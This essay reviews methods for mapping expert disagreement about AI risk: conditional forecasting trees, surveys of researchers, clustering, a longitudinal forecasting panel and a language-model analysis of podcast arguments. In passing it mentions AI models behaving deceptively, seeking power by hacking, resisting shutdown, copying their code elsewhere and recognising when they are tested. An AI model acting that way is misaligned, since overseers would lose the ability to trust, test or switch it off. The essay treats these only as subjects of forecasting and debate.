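To test whether the interviews produced more informative questions, McCaslin and colleagues compared questions from the interviews with popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold. They measured each question's VOI (how far the answer should move a forecast on average) as a percentage of the VOI of knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews averaged about 1.2% and the popular ones a little over 0.1%, a ratio of nine. A gap this large would appear about one time in 40 if the two kinds of question were equally informative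 (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was 11, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

Nine times very little is still not much. The average interview question would leave the superforecasters with almost 99% of their uncertainty about extinction.

The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The popular questions included whether AI will be able to make a full-length film on request and whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess. People presumably answer these because they find them interesting, and the websites don't select them for their bearing on extinction. Most of the interview questions had passed a screening that favoured high scores, which came partly from the same superforecasters. The result therefore shows that people who try to write informative questions about extinction can beat people who aren't trying to, but not that they need to interview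 experts first.

A better comparison would give a second team the same goal and the same number of hours, but no interviews. McCaslin and colleagues accept that forecasting websites might do as well if they rewarded informative questions. There may also be easier ways to write such questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay that builds on the institute's work, describes a very small test at a 2023 event. People wrote possible cruxes for a question about same-sex marriage in 2050, and others rated these alongside cruxes from a language model without knowing which were which. On average, the raters found the model's cruxes more informative.

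With only eight raters, one person can also have a large effect. The question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life had the highest score, 3.55%, among those due by 2030. One superforecaster gave this event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The scenario therefore made up half of that person's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the question scored 25% for them. It averaged about 0.5% for the other seven, three of whom wouldn't have changed their forecasts if the event happened. Without the 25% score, the nine-fold lead would shrink to roughly six-fold.

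This question had scored just 1.8% based on the same superforecaster's answers in the one-minute round two months earlier. Across all the questions due by 2030, the correlation between the quick and careful scores was only 0.03. The question of whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years scored zero based on every superforecaster's quick answers, but came second in the careful round. We would expect some changes when people think for 20 minutes instead of one, but changes this large suggest that the ranking is mostly noise. They also mean that the screening probably gave the interview questions less of an advantage than it seems. The scores for questions about 2050 and 2070 were much more stable for most raters.

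Different raters might have produced a different ratio. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions, including two from the websites. One of these was whether AI will beat at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam by 2040. The experts' answers gave it a score of 4.19%, higher than the score of any interview question due by 2030, though its later date probably raised its score.

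### The same event, read in opposite ways

The superforecasters and the worried experts disagreed most about the value of four questions. The table shows each question's score, followed by the average factor by which a yes would multiply the risk of extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned by 2070 | 0.37% (× 0.8) | 14.71% (× 1.5) |
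| AI beats graduate students in an exam by 2040 | 0.14% (× 1.0) | 4.19% (× 1.4) |
| Biologists expect cheap extinction-level pathogens, by 2030 | 1.37% (× 1.9) | 0.18% (× 0.8) |
| AI does much of companies' purchasing by 2030 | 0.02% (× 1.0) | 0.98% (× 1.6) |

Only four to six experts rated each question, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the first row shows how a tree can uncover a hidden assumption. If no AI passes tests of both ability and alignment by 2070, either nobody has built AGI or somebody has built one that isn't aligned. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have been thinking of the first possibility, which is reassuring. The experts presumably had the second in mind. The two groups could agree about how dangerous each possibility would be and still move their forecasts in opposite directions. Splitting the question in two would show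 whether they agree.

The interviews also reveal differences that a single probability would not show. Fifteen of the 21 experts named warning signs directly related to alignment, but other interviewees described quite different paths. One began with the election of a US president who believes extreme conspiracy theories, continued with a biological agent that could cause extinction, and ended in biological warfare. Another began with no progress on regulating AI and ended with most people communicating mostly with an AI. Alignment research might reassure many of the experts but do little to reassure the person who fears biological warfare.

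We know much less about why some experts aren't worried. McCaslin and colleagues found interviewees through their funders and contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%. No one asked the experts about combinations of events, so the diagram of their views in *Conditional Trees* shows three separate questions side by side.

### When people divide up the future differently

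*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* raises a deeper problem, which is that people think with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to build their picture of the world. In the essay's example, Arjun thinks about the general competence of institutions, while Bernice thinks about how well a government would handle each particular crisis, so two questions that both seem essential to Bernice may be almost the same question to Arjun.

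Suppose Arjun and Bernice both put the risk of extinction at 1%, and both say it would double if governments mishandled an AI blacklist scandal. They say the same about governments mishandling a deadly AI accident. Their answers are identical if we ask about one event at a time. But Arjun thinks governments that mishandle the scandal will certainly mishandle the accident too, so his estimate after both failures is still 2%. Bernice treats the two failures as independent, so her estimate doubles again to 4%.

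The superforecasters' 16 combinations could reveal a difference like this, but only for the four events on the list, two of which came from the same interviewee. The essay proposes that Arjun and Bernice each make a tree and then forecast on the other's. They could then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or which events tend to occur together. Bernice might also find something in Arjun's tree that she had never considered.

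The essay also differs from the study on how to handle inconsistent forecasts. In its example, an expert puts a risk at 10%, then thinks about one related event and gives answers that imply 13%. McCaslin and colleagues asked people to revise some kinds of inconsistent answers, while the essay treats the inconsistency as a sign that the event was worth thinking about. It may also be a sign of confusion, since some superforecasters' first answers implied that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. Keeping both sets of answers and asking again a week later would help distinguish new insights from mistakes.

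### Have forecasts moved as people said they would?

If an event is a crux for someone, their forecast should change when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, so their trees have not yet been tested this way. In August 2024, the institute posted four of the most informative questions on Metaculus, in the series *Conditional Trees* (2024), and on Manifold. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* still listed all four as open and had attracted very little trading. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had only 16 forecasters in January 2025, whereas a question about brain emulation in the comparison set had 424. McCaslin and colleagues had suspected that complicated questions would be less fun to answer.

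Two of the shortlisted questions could resolve early. The first resolves yes if a top AI company publicly reports that one of its leading models behaved deceptively, so a published safety test might be enough. The superforecasters said a yes would roughly triple their estimates on average, while the experts' estimates would hardly change. The second is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power by hacking, for instance. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits the hacking example, but it is unclear from the wording whether stopping a test would count as disabling the system.

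Even then, other changes could obscure the effect. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues think the news or working through the combinations may have caused this. For most of the questions due by 2030, forecasters said the answer would change their estimates by much less. A useful test would therefore need forecasts from just before and just after an event.

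In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

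If forecasters had reacted as those experts said they would, later estimates should have been around 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists after o3's result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, using a slightly broader definition of the disaster. Their median estimate was still 0.3%. The two panels may have shared few members, and some people may not have heard about o3. Still, the low median is a reason to doubt that the test mattered as much to experts as their conditional forecasts implied.

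Parry and colleagues also asked their panel in advance how the results of an experiment would change their forecasts. The experiment tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Of the 65 people who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

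That is the direction we would expect, but surprise at the results may not be the reason. Six of the 15 people who had predicted the experiment best, and so had the least to learn from it, lowered their forecasts. That is 40%, the same share as in the whole group. By then, everyone had also seen the other participants' forecasts, which could have led them to change their own. Parry and colleagues report how the group's forecasts changed, but don't compare each person's new forecast with what that person had said in advance.

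## Surveys that sort experts into worldview clusters

The organisers of the 2023 collaboration chose who counted as concerned and who as skeptical, and the two worldviews in the 2025 joint statement came from people who had already published them. With a survey, researchers can look for groups without deciding in advance who belongs to them, by asking many experts the same questions and seeing which answers go together. The hard part is telling real groups from ones the method created.

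### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and members of the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. The few safety researchers came mostly from the fellowship. There were probably just seven, since their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh.

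Respondents said how well they knew eight technical terms and when they thought humanity should build AGI, here meaning AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write the statements, Field had Claude, a language model, pick out the main objections to worrying about AI from 42 interview transcripts. The table gives the results for seven of the nine statements.

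| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
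| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

People who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off, and to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls this the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance.

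The statement about turning an AI off divided respondents most. Those who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8. Ratings of the statement about self-preservation hardly differed between professions, although the idea is central to the agent view. Safety researchers and engineers may therefore disagree less about whether an AI would try to stay on than about whether people could turn it off anyway. This is only a guess, because the sample included just seven safety researchers, but it would make a good question for a double crux conversation.

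These are groups of beliefs, and Field doesn't report sorting the respondents themselves into groups. Many would be hard to place. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both, combining a belief from each view. Someone who thinks the public debate exaggerates a real danger could reasonably hold both beliefs.

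When Field asked about misconceptions, some respondents raised different worries. One wrote that the pressing problem was unethical companies, and another pointed to slow harms such as inequality and the spread of fake news. None of the nine statements covers these concerns, so the correlations couldn't have revealed them as a third view.

### Does unfamiliarity explain skepticism?

Many of Field's respondents barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract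 misreports as the share who had heard of it.

People can understand an idea without knowing its name. At least 14% of respondents must have expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives while knowing little or nothing about the term for this idea. Over 40% also had little or no familiarity with two established machine-learning terms, but presumably few people would conclude that these respondents don't understand machine learning.

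Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

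Reading about AI safety may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. Recruitment could also have produced much of this weak link. Suppose 87 people answered, and seven of them were safety researchers who rated their knowledge of the term two points higher than everyone else did. Even if familiarity had nothing to do with worry among the other 80, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.17, given the safety researchers' much lower ratings for "overstated" and a standard deviation of about 1.3 for familiarity. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the link remains.

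To test whether exposure changes views, researchers have to assign it at random. Field did this on a small scale by giving each respondent one of four short texts, three about dangerous technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. When respondents rated the statements again, they were slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this second rating, about 22 for each text.

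Field interprets the small changes as a sign that worldviews are robust. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that skeptics mainly lack information, unless a five-minute text is too short to supply it. A safety course with more applicants than places would be a better test, if the organisers chose participants by lottery and surveyed all applicants before and after the course.

### What open-ended interviews catch

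The transcripts Field used came from an earlier project by the researcher Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 about the future of AI and its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and 83 agreed to share anonymous transcripts. Random selection avoids filling the sample with friends and colleagues, but it doesn't remove the bias from people who decline.

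Gates asked interviewees what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 people who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. Similarly, nine of the 30 people who said that humanity would never build very advanced AI also estimated when it would arrive. A fixed question would have recorded only one answer from each of them and hidden their hesitation.

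The interviews also show that people reject the argument for different reasons. Some thought engineers would solve the problem during normal development. Others expected tests to catch any failures, thought AI didn't need to be perfectly aligned, or pointed out that humans have the same problem. All of them might give the same rating to "catastrophic risks are overstated", yet different evidence should change their minds. Evidence that AI models can recognise when somebody is testing them should matter a lot to a person who relies on tests and much less to the others.

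Gates's results also weaken the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments. Thirty interviewees had never heard of AI alignment but accepted the argument when Gates explained it, and people who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept the argument.

Because the conversations were flexible, participants didn't all answer the same questions. Gates often didn't ask skeptical interviewees whether they might work on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. One person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked it. Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is encouraging, but they were judging the effect themselves, and a lasting effect could be anything from a new career plan to a slightly different opinion.

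Interviews can also reach opinions that nobody has published. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts, started from the observation that many ideas exist only in people's heads and lunch conversations. A survey based only on published arguments will leave these ideas out.

### How an algorithm finds groups

Clustering algorithms sort people by how similar their answers are. In this invented example, six experts rate three statements from 1 to 5.

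| | AI will remain a tool | We can switch it off | It will resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bruno | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Chen | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Dora | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Emil | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Farah | 1 | 1 | 4 |

We can measure the distance between two people by adding up the differences between their answers. Asha is 2 points from Bruno (1 + 0 + 1) and 11 from Dora (4 + 3 + 4). A common grouping method called k-means usually squares the differences before adding them. The researcher chooses the number of groups. If she chooses two, the program might start with Asha and Dora as the centres and put everyone else with the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, sorts everyone again, and repeats these steps until nobody changes group. It soon stops here, with Asha, Bruno and Chen in one group and the others in the second.

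The program would have returned two groups whatever the answers were. Suppose ten experts have evenly spaced scores for general worry about AI, from 1 to 10. K-means will still split them into 1–5 and 6–10, with averages of 3 and 8. This split accounts for 76% of the variation in the scores, but such a high figure isn't evidence of two camps, since the scores have no gap anywhere. The split separates the experts who score 5 and 6, although they almost agree, and groups the expert who scores 5 with the one who scores 1. Even when the scores follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle, splitting them in two accounts for 64% of the variation.

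Correlations like those in Field's survey have the same weakness. If people's answers mostly depend on how worried they are overall, the least worried will tend to agree with all the "tool" statements and the most worried with all the "agent" ones. The statements would then be correlated whether the experts fell into two camps or along a single spectrum.

Researchers can check whether groups are stable by removing some people and running the program again. If the two least worried of our ten experts drop out, the dividing line moves to between 6 and 7, so the expert who scores 6 changes camp even though her answers are the same. A stable line isn't enough to show that camps exist, because with thousands of people spread evenly along the spectrum, the line would stay near the middle every time. Researchers can also run the program on simulated answers that have the same averages and correlations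 but contain no groups. If the simulated answers split just as cleanly, the split in the real answers is not evidence of camps.

Another check is to repeat the survey with people recruited differently. A researcher who invites safety fellows and conference authors may find a gap only because she invited few people in between.

The most useful check is probably to hide some answers and try to predict them. If knowing that Dora is in the "agent" group helps us guess her views on, say, export controls, we learn something new about her from the group. But the group should be compared with a simple score for how worried she is, because groups are worth having only if they predict answers that the score can't. In the example of the ten experts, guessing each person's score from their group's average would miss by 1.2 points on average, so replacing scores with groups loses information.

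### Q methodology

People also use rating scales differently. One expert might rate three statements 5, 4 and 3, while another rates them 3, 2 and 1. The program would calculate a large distance between the two experts, even though they ranked the statements in the same order.

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, compares how people rank the same set of statements. Researchers collect a few dozen statements that cover the range of opinion, and choose perhaps 20 to 40 people who are likely to disagree. Each person sorts the statements into a grid with a fixed number of places, from "most disagree" to "most agree", which forces them to decide which statements matter most to them. The researchers then use a statistical technique called factor analysis to group people with similar overall rankings, rather than to group related statements as is common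 in ordinary survey analysis. This gives them a small number of typical rankings. They also ask people why they put certain statements at the ends of the grid.

Suppose three people sort five statements about AI.

| | Greta | Hamid | Mina |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems will resist being switched off | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Companies will cut corners on safety | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| A few companies will gain too much power | 0 | 0 | +2 |
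| Normal engineering will fix most failures | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| The danger is overstated | −2 | −1 | −1 |

To get the correlation between two people, we multiply their scores for each statement, add up the results and divide by 10, the sum of either person's squared scores. Greta and Hamid have a correlation of 0.8, so they probably share a viewpoint. Greta and Mina have a correlation of −0.1. Both reject the claim that the danger is overstated, but they worry about different things. With more statements and more people like Mina, a Q study could identify the third view that Field's respondents expressed only in their comments. A person can also be close to two typical rankings at once, so the method doesn't have to put everyone in a single camp.

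Rankings record which reasons matter most to each person but not how strong those reasons are overall, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could sort the statements identically. A group of 30 carefully chosen people also can't show how common each viewpoint is. Researchers would need an ordinary survey for that, which could use the statements that best separated the viewpoints.

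### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute is better placed than most to test whether its groups are real, because the same people keep answering new questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI roughly every month and explain them in writing. The panel began in June 2025 and should run for about three years. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants don't debate one another, partly because debate had resolved few disagreements in the institute's 2022 tournament.

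For many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess, which lets Murphy and colleagues separate disagreement from uncertainty. Suppose one expert gives even odds that AI will assist with 10% or 20% of work hours by 2030, and another gives even odds to 20% or 30%. The variance within each forecast is 25, and the variance between their averages (15% and 25%) is also 25, so disagreement makes up half of the total. Across LEAP's questions, it made up 51%. A survey that asked only for best guesses would have missed the uncertainty within each forecast, and so would not have shown that many experts who seem to disagree think the other could be right.

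Profession explains very little of this disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its LEAP panel, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance. Any schools of thought must therefore include people from several of these professions. The safety researchers in Field's survey differed from other experts, but they answered questions about danger, while LEAP's first questions were mostly about progress and adoption.

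The experts disagreed widely on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. According to Murphy and colleagues, optimists often pointed to AI's recent gold medals at the mathematical olympiad, while many pessimists thought current AI couldn't produce the new ideas required. Some pessimists gave low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and the award.

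Clustering by the numbers alone would put these two kinds of pessimist together, although only the first kind's forecasts depend on doubts about what AI can do.

Some answers aren't direct statements of belief. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists whether AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030, it wanted them to forecast what the panel would say in 2030. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it might give rapid progress a low figure. The institute first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities, then revised its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

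### Schools of thought and changes of mind in 2026

Murphy and colleagues planned to look for schools of thought in the forecasts with standard clustering methods, then read the written reasons to understand each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of its three surveys from April to July 2026 don't report any such groups, but they do show where forecasters' reasons differ. Sometimes forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the same event. When Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, some took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict releases soon. Others argued that governments have less need to act if companies restrain themselves.

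People also disagree about the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would do much to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Several others thought AI might reduce poverty too. The two groups could agree about what AI will be able to do in a laboratory and still forecast different numbers of deaths.

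*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) concludes that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect highly capable AI to have different effects, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The 2023 collaboration found much the same pattern for catastrophe. If this holds more widely, grouping experts by when they expect AGI would put many people with opposing worldviews in the same group.

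LEAP can also show whether individuals change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panellists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individuals changed their forecasts much more than these averages did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and 74% stayed within one point.

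Some of those changes may be noise, since people often answer differently when asked the same question twice. The institute could estimate how much is noise by asking part of the panel again after a week, when little about AI would have changed. Without that retest, we can't tell whether the 11% became more skeptical or just answered inconsistently.

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any debate between them. News of AI progress is a plausible explanation. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had, so they had a larger error to correct. But both groups were forecasting how important AI will be, and two people can agree about that while one expects a catastrophe and the other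 a golden age.

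## Extracting the premises behind opposed views from recorded interviews

Panels and interviews depend on experts agreeing to take part, but many prominent people have already explained their views on AI in public. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose conversations typically last two to three hours. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* covers 491 of the podcast's first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The researchers wanted to find where opposing arguments diverge, and whether they differ over facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values.

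### Five types of premise

The researchers treat an argument as a chain of premises that leads to a conclusion. They give each premise one of five types.

| Type | What the premise does | Example from a guest's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | States what is or was the case | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | Predicts what will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
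| Causal | States that one thing causes, influences or prevents another | A personal AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts to manipulate its owner |
| Definitional | Sets out what a term covers | True connection means being deeply seen and understood |
| Evaluative | Judges something good or bad | Replacing human contact with AI in dating is undesirable |

The type of premise matters because it suggests how people might settle a disagreement. They can wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and they can test some causal claims.

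### How the models look for a root disagreement

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, do each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compares their answers and makes the final decision. The models first summarise what a guest said about AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. From the summary they extract the guest's conclusions, the premises the guest stated, and any unstated premises the argument needs to make sense. They then link the premises into chains, typically of five premises each, and check the result for gaps and wrong labels.

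This gave the researchers 1,943 conclusions about AI from 364 guest appearances. The models sorted the conclusions by topic and labelled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. There were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk, which make 9,222 possible pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion. The researchers dropped 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person.

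For each remaining pair, the models check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they look for premises that make incompatible claims about the same thing. They then check whether each of these disagreements would disappear if the two people settled another one. Those that wouldn't are called roots. The models found conflicting premises in 7,477 pairs, with an average of 1.7 roots per pair.

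### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The researchers' main example compares Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who thinks AGI will almost certainly destroy human civilisation in the end. Fridman interviewed them in separate episodes. LeCun's chain of 15 premises leads to the conclusion that people overstate the catastrophic risks, which gradual development and countermeasures can manage. Yampolskiy's chain of eight leads to the conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements.

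| Question | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Root? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Yes | No, it will keep improving and eventually modify itself | Forecast | Yes |
| 2. Can good AIs stop rogue ones? | Yes | There is no second chance | Causal | Yes |
| 3. Will countermeasures emerge, as they did for earlier technologies? | Yes | There is no second chance | Factual | Yes |
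| 4. Will adding guardrails step by step make AI safe? | Yes | That would take software with no bugs for a century or more | Causal | Follows from 1 |
| 5. Can developers rely on built-in rules, such as obeying humans? | Yes | No test can make them certain | Factual | Follows from 1 |
| 6. Do better AIs become easier to control? | Yes | No, they can store parts of their code elsewhere | Causal | Follows from 1 |
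| 7. What is safe AI like? | A turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades | A perpetual motion machine | Causal | Follows from 1 |

This is much easier to use than two long recordings. A listener would learn from it that the turbojets and perpetual motion machines matter less than whether safety work can keep pace with AI.

The labels are not entirely convincing, because the second and third disagreements may be a single disagreement about whether anything would stop a dangerous AI in time. Yampolskiy relies on the same premise in both, that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. LeCun could accept this premise and still expect good AIs or other countermeasures to prevent the disaster.

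The fifth disagreement may not follow from the first. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that developers have not made any system safe at its current level of ability, and he suspects that people have tricked every language model into doing something unintended. Even if LeCun persuaded him that progress will be gradual, he would presumably still distrust the guardrails.

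Yampolskiy also tells Fridman that defenders can keep up with AI "for a while", though not indefinitely. One person could believe both that the risks are manageable for now and that nobody can guarantee control forever. Read this way, the two conclusions arguably don't contradict each other, so the pair should have failed the first test.

Fridman asked Yampolskiy about LeCun's view that people control AI because they build it. Yampolskiy's first objection was that people no longer design AI in that sense. They supply data and computing power, the system grows like a plant, and they then spend years finding out what it can do. This objection isn't among the seven disagreements, although it may appear in another of his chains. The researchers found it when they combined all the guests' arguments, and they describe design versus emergence as the central tension in the debate about existential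 risk.

### Which premises people disagree about

The researchers calculate an expected result by assuming that people are equally likely to disagree about any premise, so that each type's share of the disagreements would match its share of the premises. Facts are 12 of LeCun and Yampolskiy's 23 premises (52%) but one in three of their roots. Forecasts are three of the 23 premises (13%) and also one in three roots. The researchers calculate these percentages for every pair and average them. The table shows the averages for existential risk and for a smaller debate about AI companionship and other human relationships with AI.

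| Type | Existential risk: expected | Existential risk: share of roots | Companionship: expected | Companionship: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up two thirds of the roots about existential risk. The researchers randomly resampled the conclusions 2,000 times and recalculated the averages each time. Chance doesn't seem to explain the gaps for causal claims, forecasts, facts or values. In a third debate, about jobs, forecasts alone made up almost half of the roots.

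In the debate over AI companionship, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that AI can reduce loneliness and said that 80% of conversations with her company's chatbot make people feel better. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, objected to AI personas on dating platforms because he values human contact more. He didn't dispute figures like Kuyda's, so better measurements of users' moods wouldn't settle the disagreement.

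But the evidence for a general difference is weak. The companionship debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and chance could explain why values and definitions cause more disagreement than expected. In about three quarters of the pairs, the two conclusions didn't contradict each other. Values also make up a larger share of the roots of disagreement than in the existential-risk debate, partly because guests in the companionship debate used more value premises.

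We should also be careful with the finding that people rarely disagree about facts, because speakers often choose facts that everybody accepts. For example, Yampolskiy says that perpetual motion machines are impossible, which LeCun would hardly dispute. Facts caused fewer disagreements than expected in all three debates, as we would predict if people generally argue from accepted facts to contested conclusions.

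The finding also depends on counting forecasts separately. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* had four types of premise, none of them for forecasts. Together, facts and forecasts make up 45% of the roots about existential risk, close to the expected 49%. Separating them is still useful, because people can check a fact today but may have to wait decades to check a forecast.

Labelling may also account for some of the gap. The paper sets out two existential-risk comparisons in full, with five root disagreements between them. Two of the five set a fact against a causal claim, and the models labelled both disagreements causal. If a disagreement counted as factual only when both premises were facts, and each side's premise were picked at random, about 15% of disagreements would be factual (0.386 × 0.386), less than the 19% that the models labelled factual. This calculation exaggerates the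 effect of labelling, since opposing premises about the same thing will often share a type. The researchers could measure the effect by counting the types of both premises in every disagreement.

### What people checked

Two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed the chains the models had extracted from the same 30. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains. When they reviewed a new set from June 2026, both fully accepted 196 of 200, and neither found anything invented.

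That is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a chain. But language models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't compare the summaries with the interviews. If a summary had dropped a qualification such as Yampolskiy's "for a while", a chain could match the summary and still misrepresent him.

For the later stages, the paper mostly reports how often the models agreed with one another. DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the conflicts about existential risk, and they traced 60% to exactly the same premises. When the models sorted disagreements into roots and others, both matched the final decision 72.5% of the time. Out of 21,524 labels, the researchers read and resolved 31 that didn't fit the five types, and they discuss six pairs in detail. They don't report asking independent reviewers whether the disagreements are real or the roots are correct, although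 all the percentages in the table depend on this.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The researchers could give people 100 pairs and see whether they choose the same roots. The case of LeCun and Yampolskiy suggests that careful readers would sometimes choose different ones.

### When a model supplies the missing premise

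People often leave their values unstated, so a method that used only stated premises would miss many conflicts over values. The researchers report that 42.5% of the value premises in their chains were unstated. Using models to supply these premises partly answers the objection that such conflicts stay hidden in podcasts, provided the models supply the right ones.

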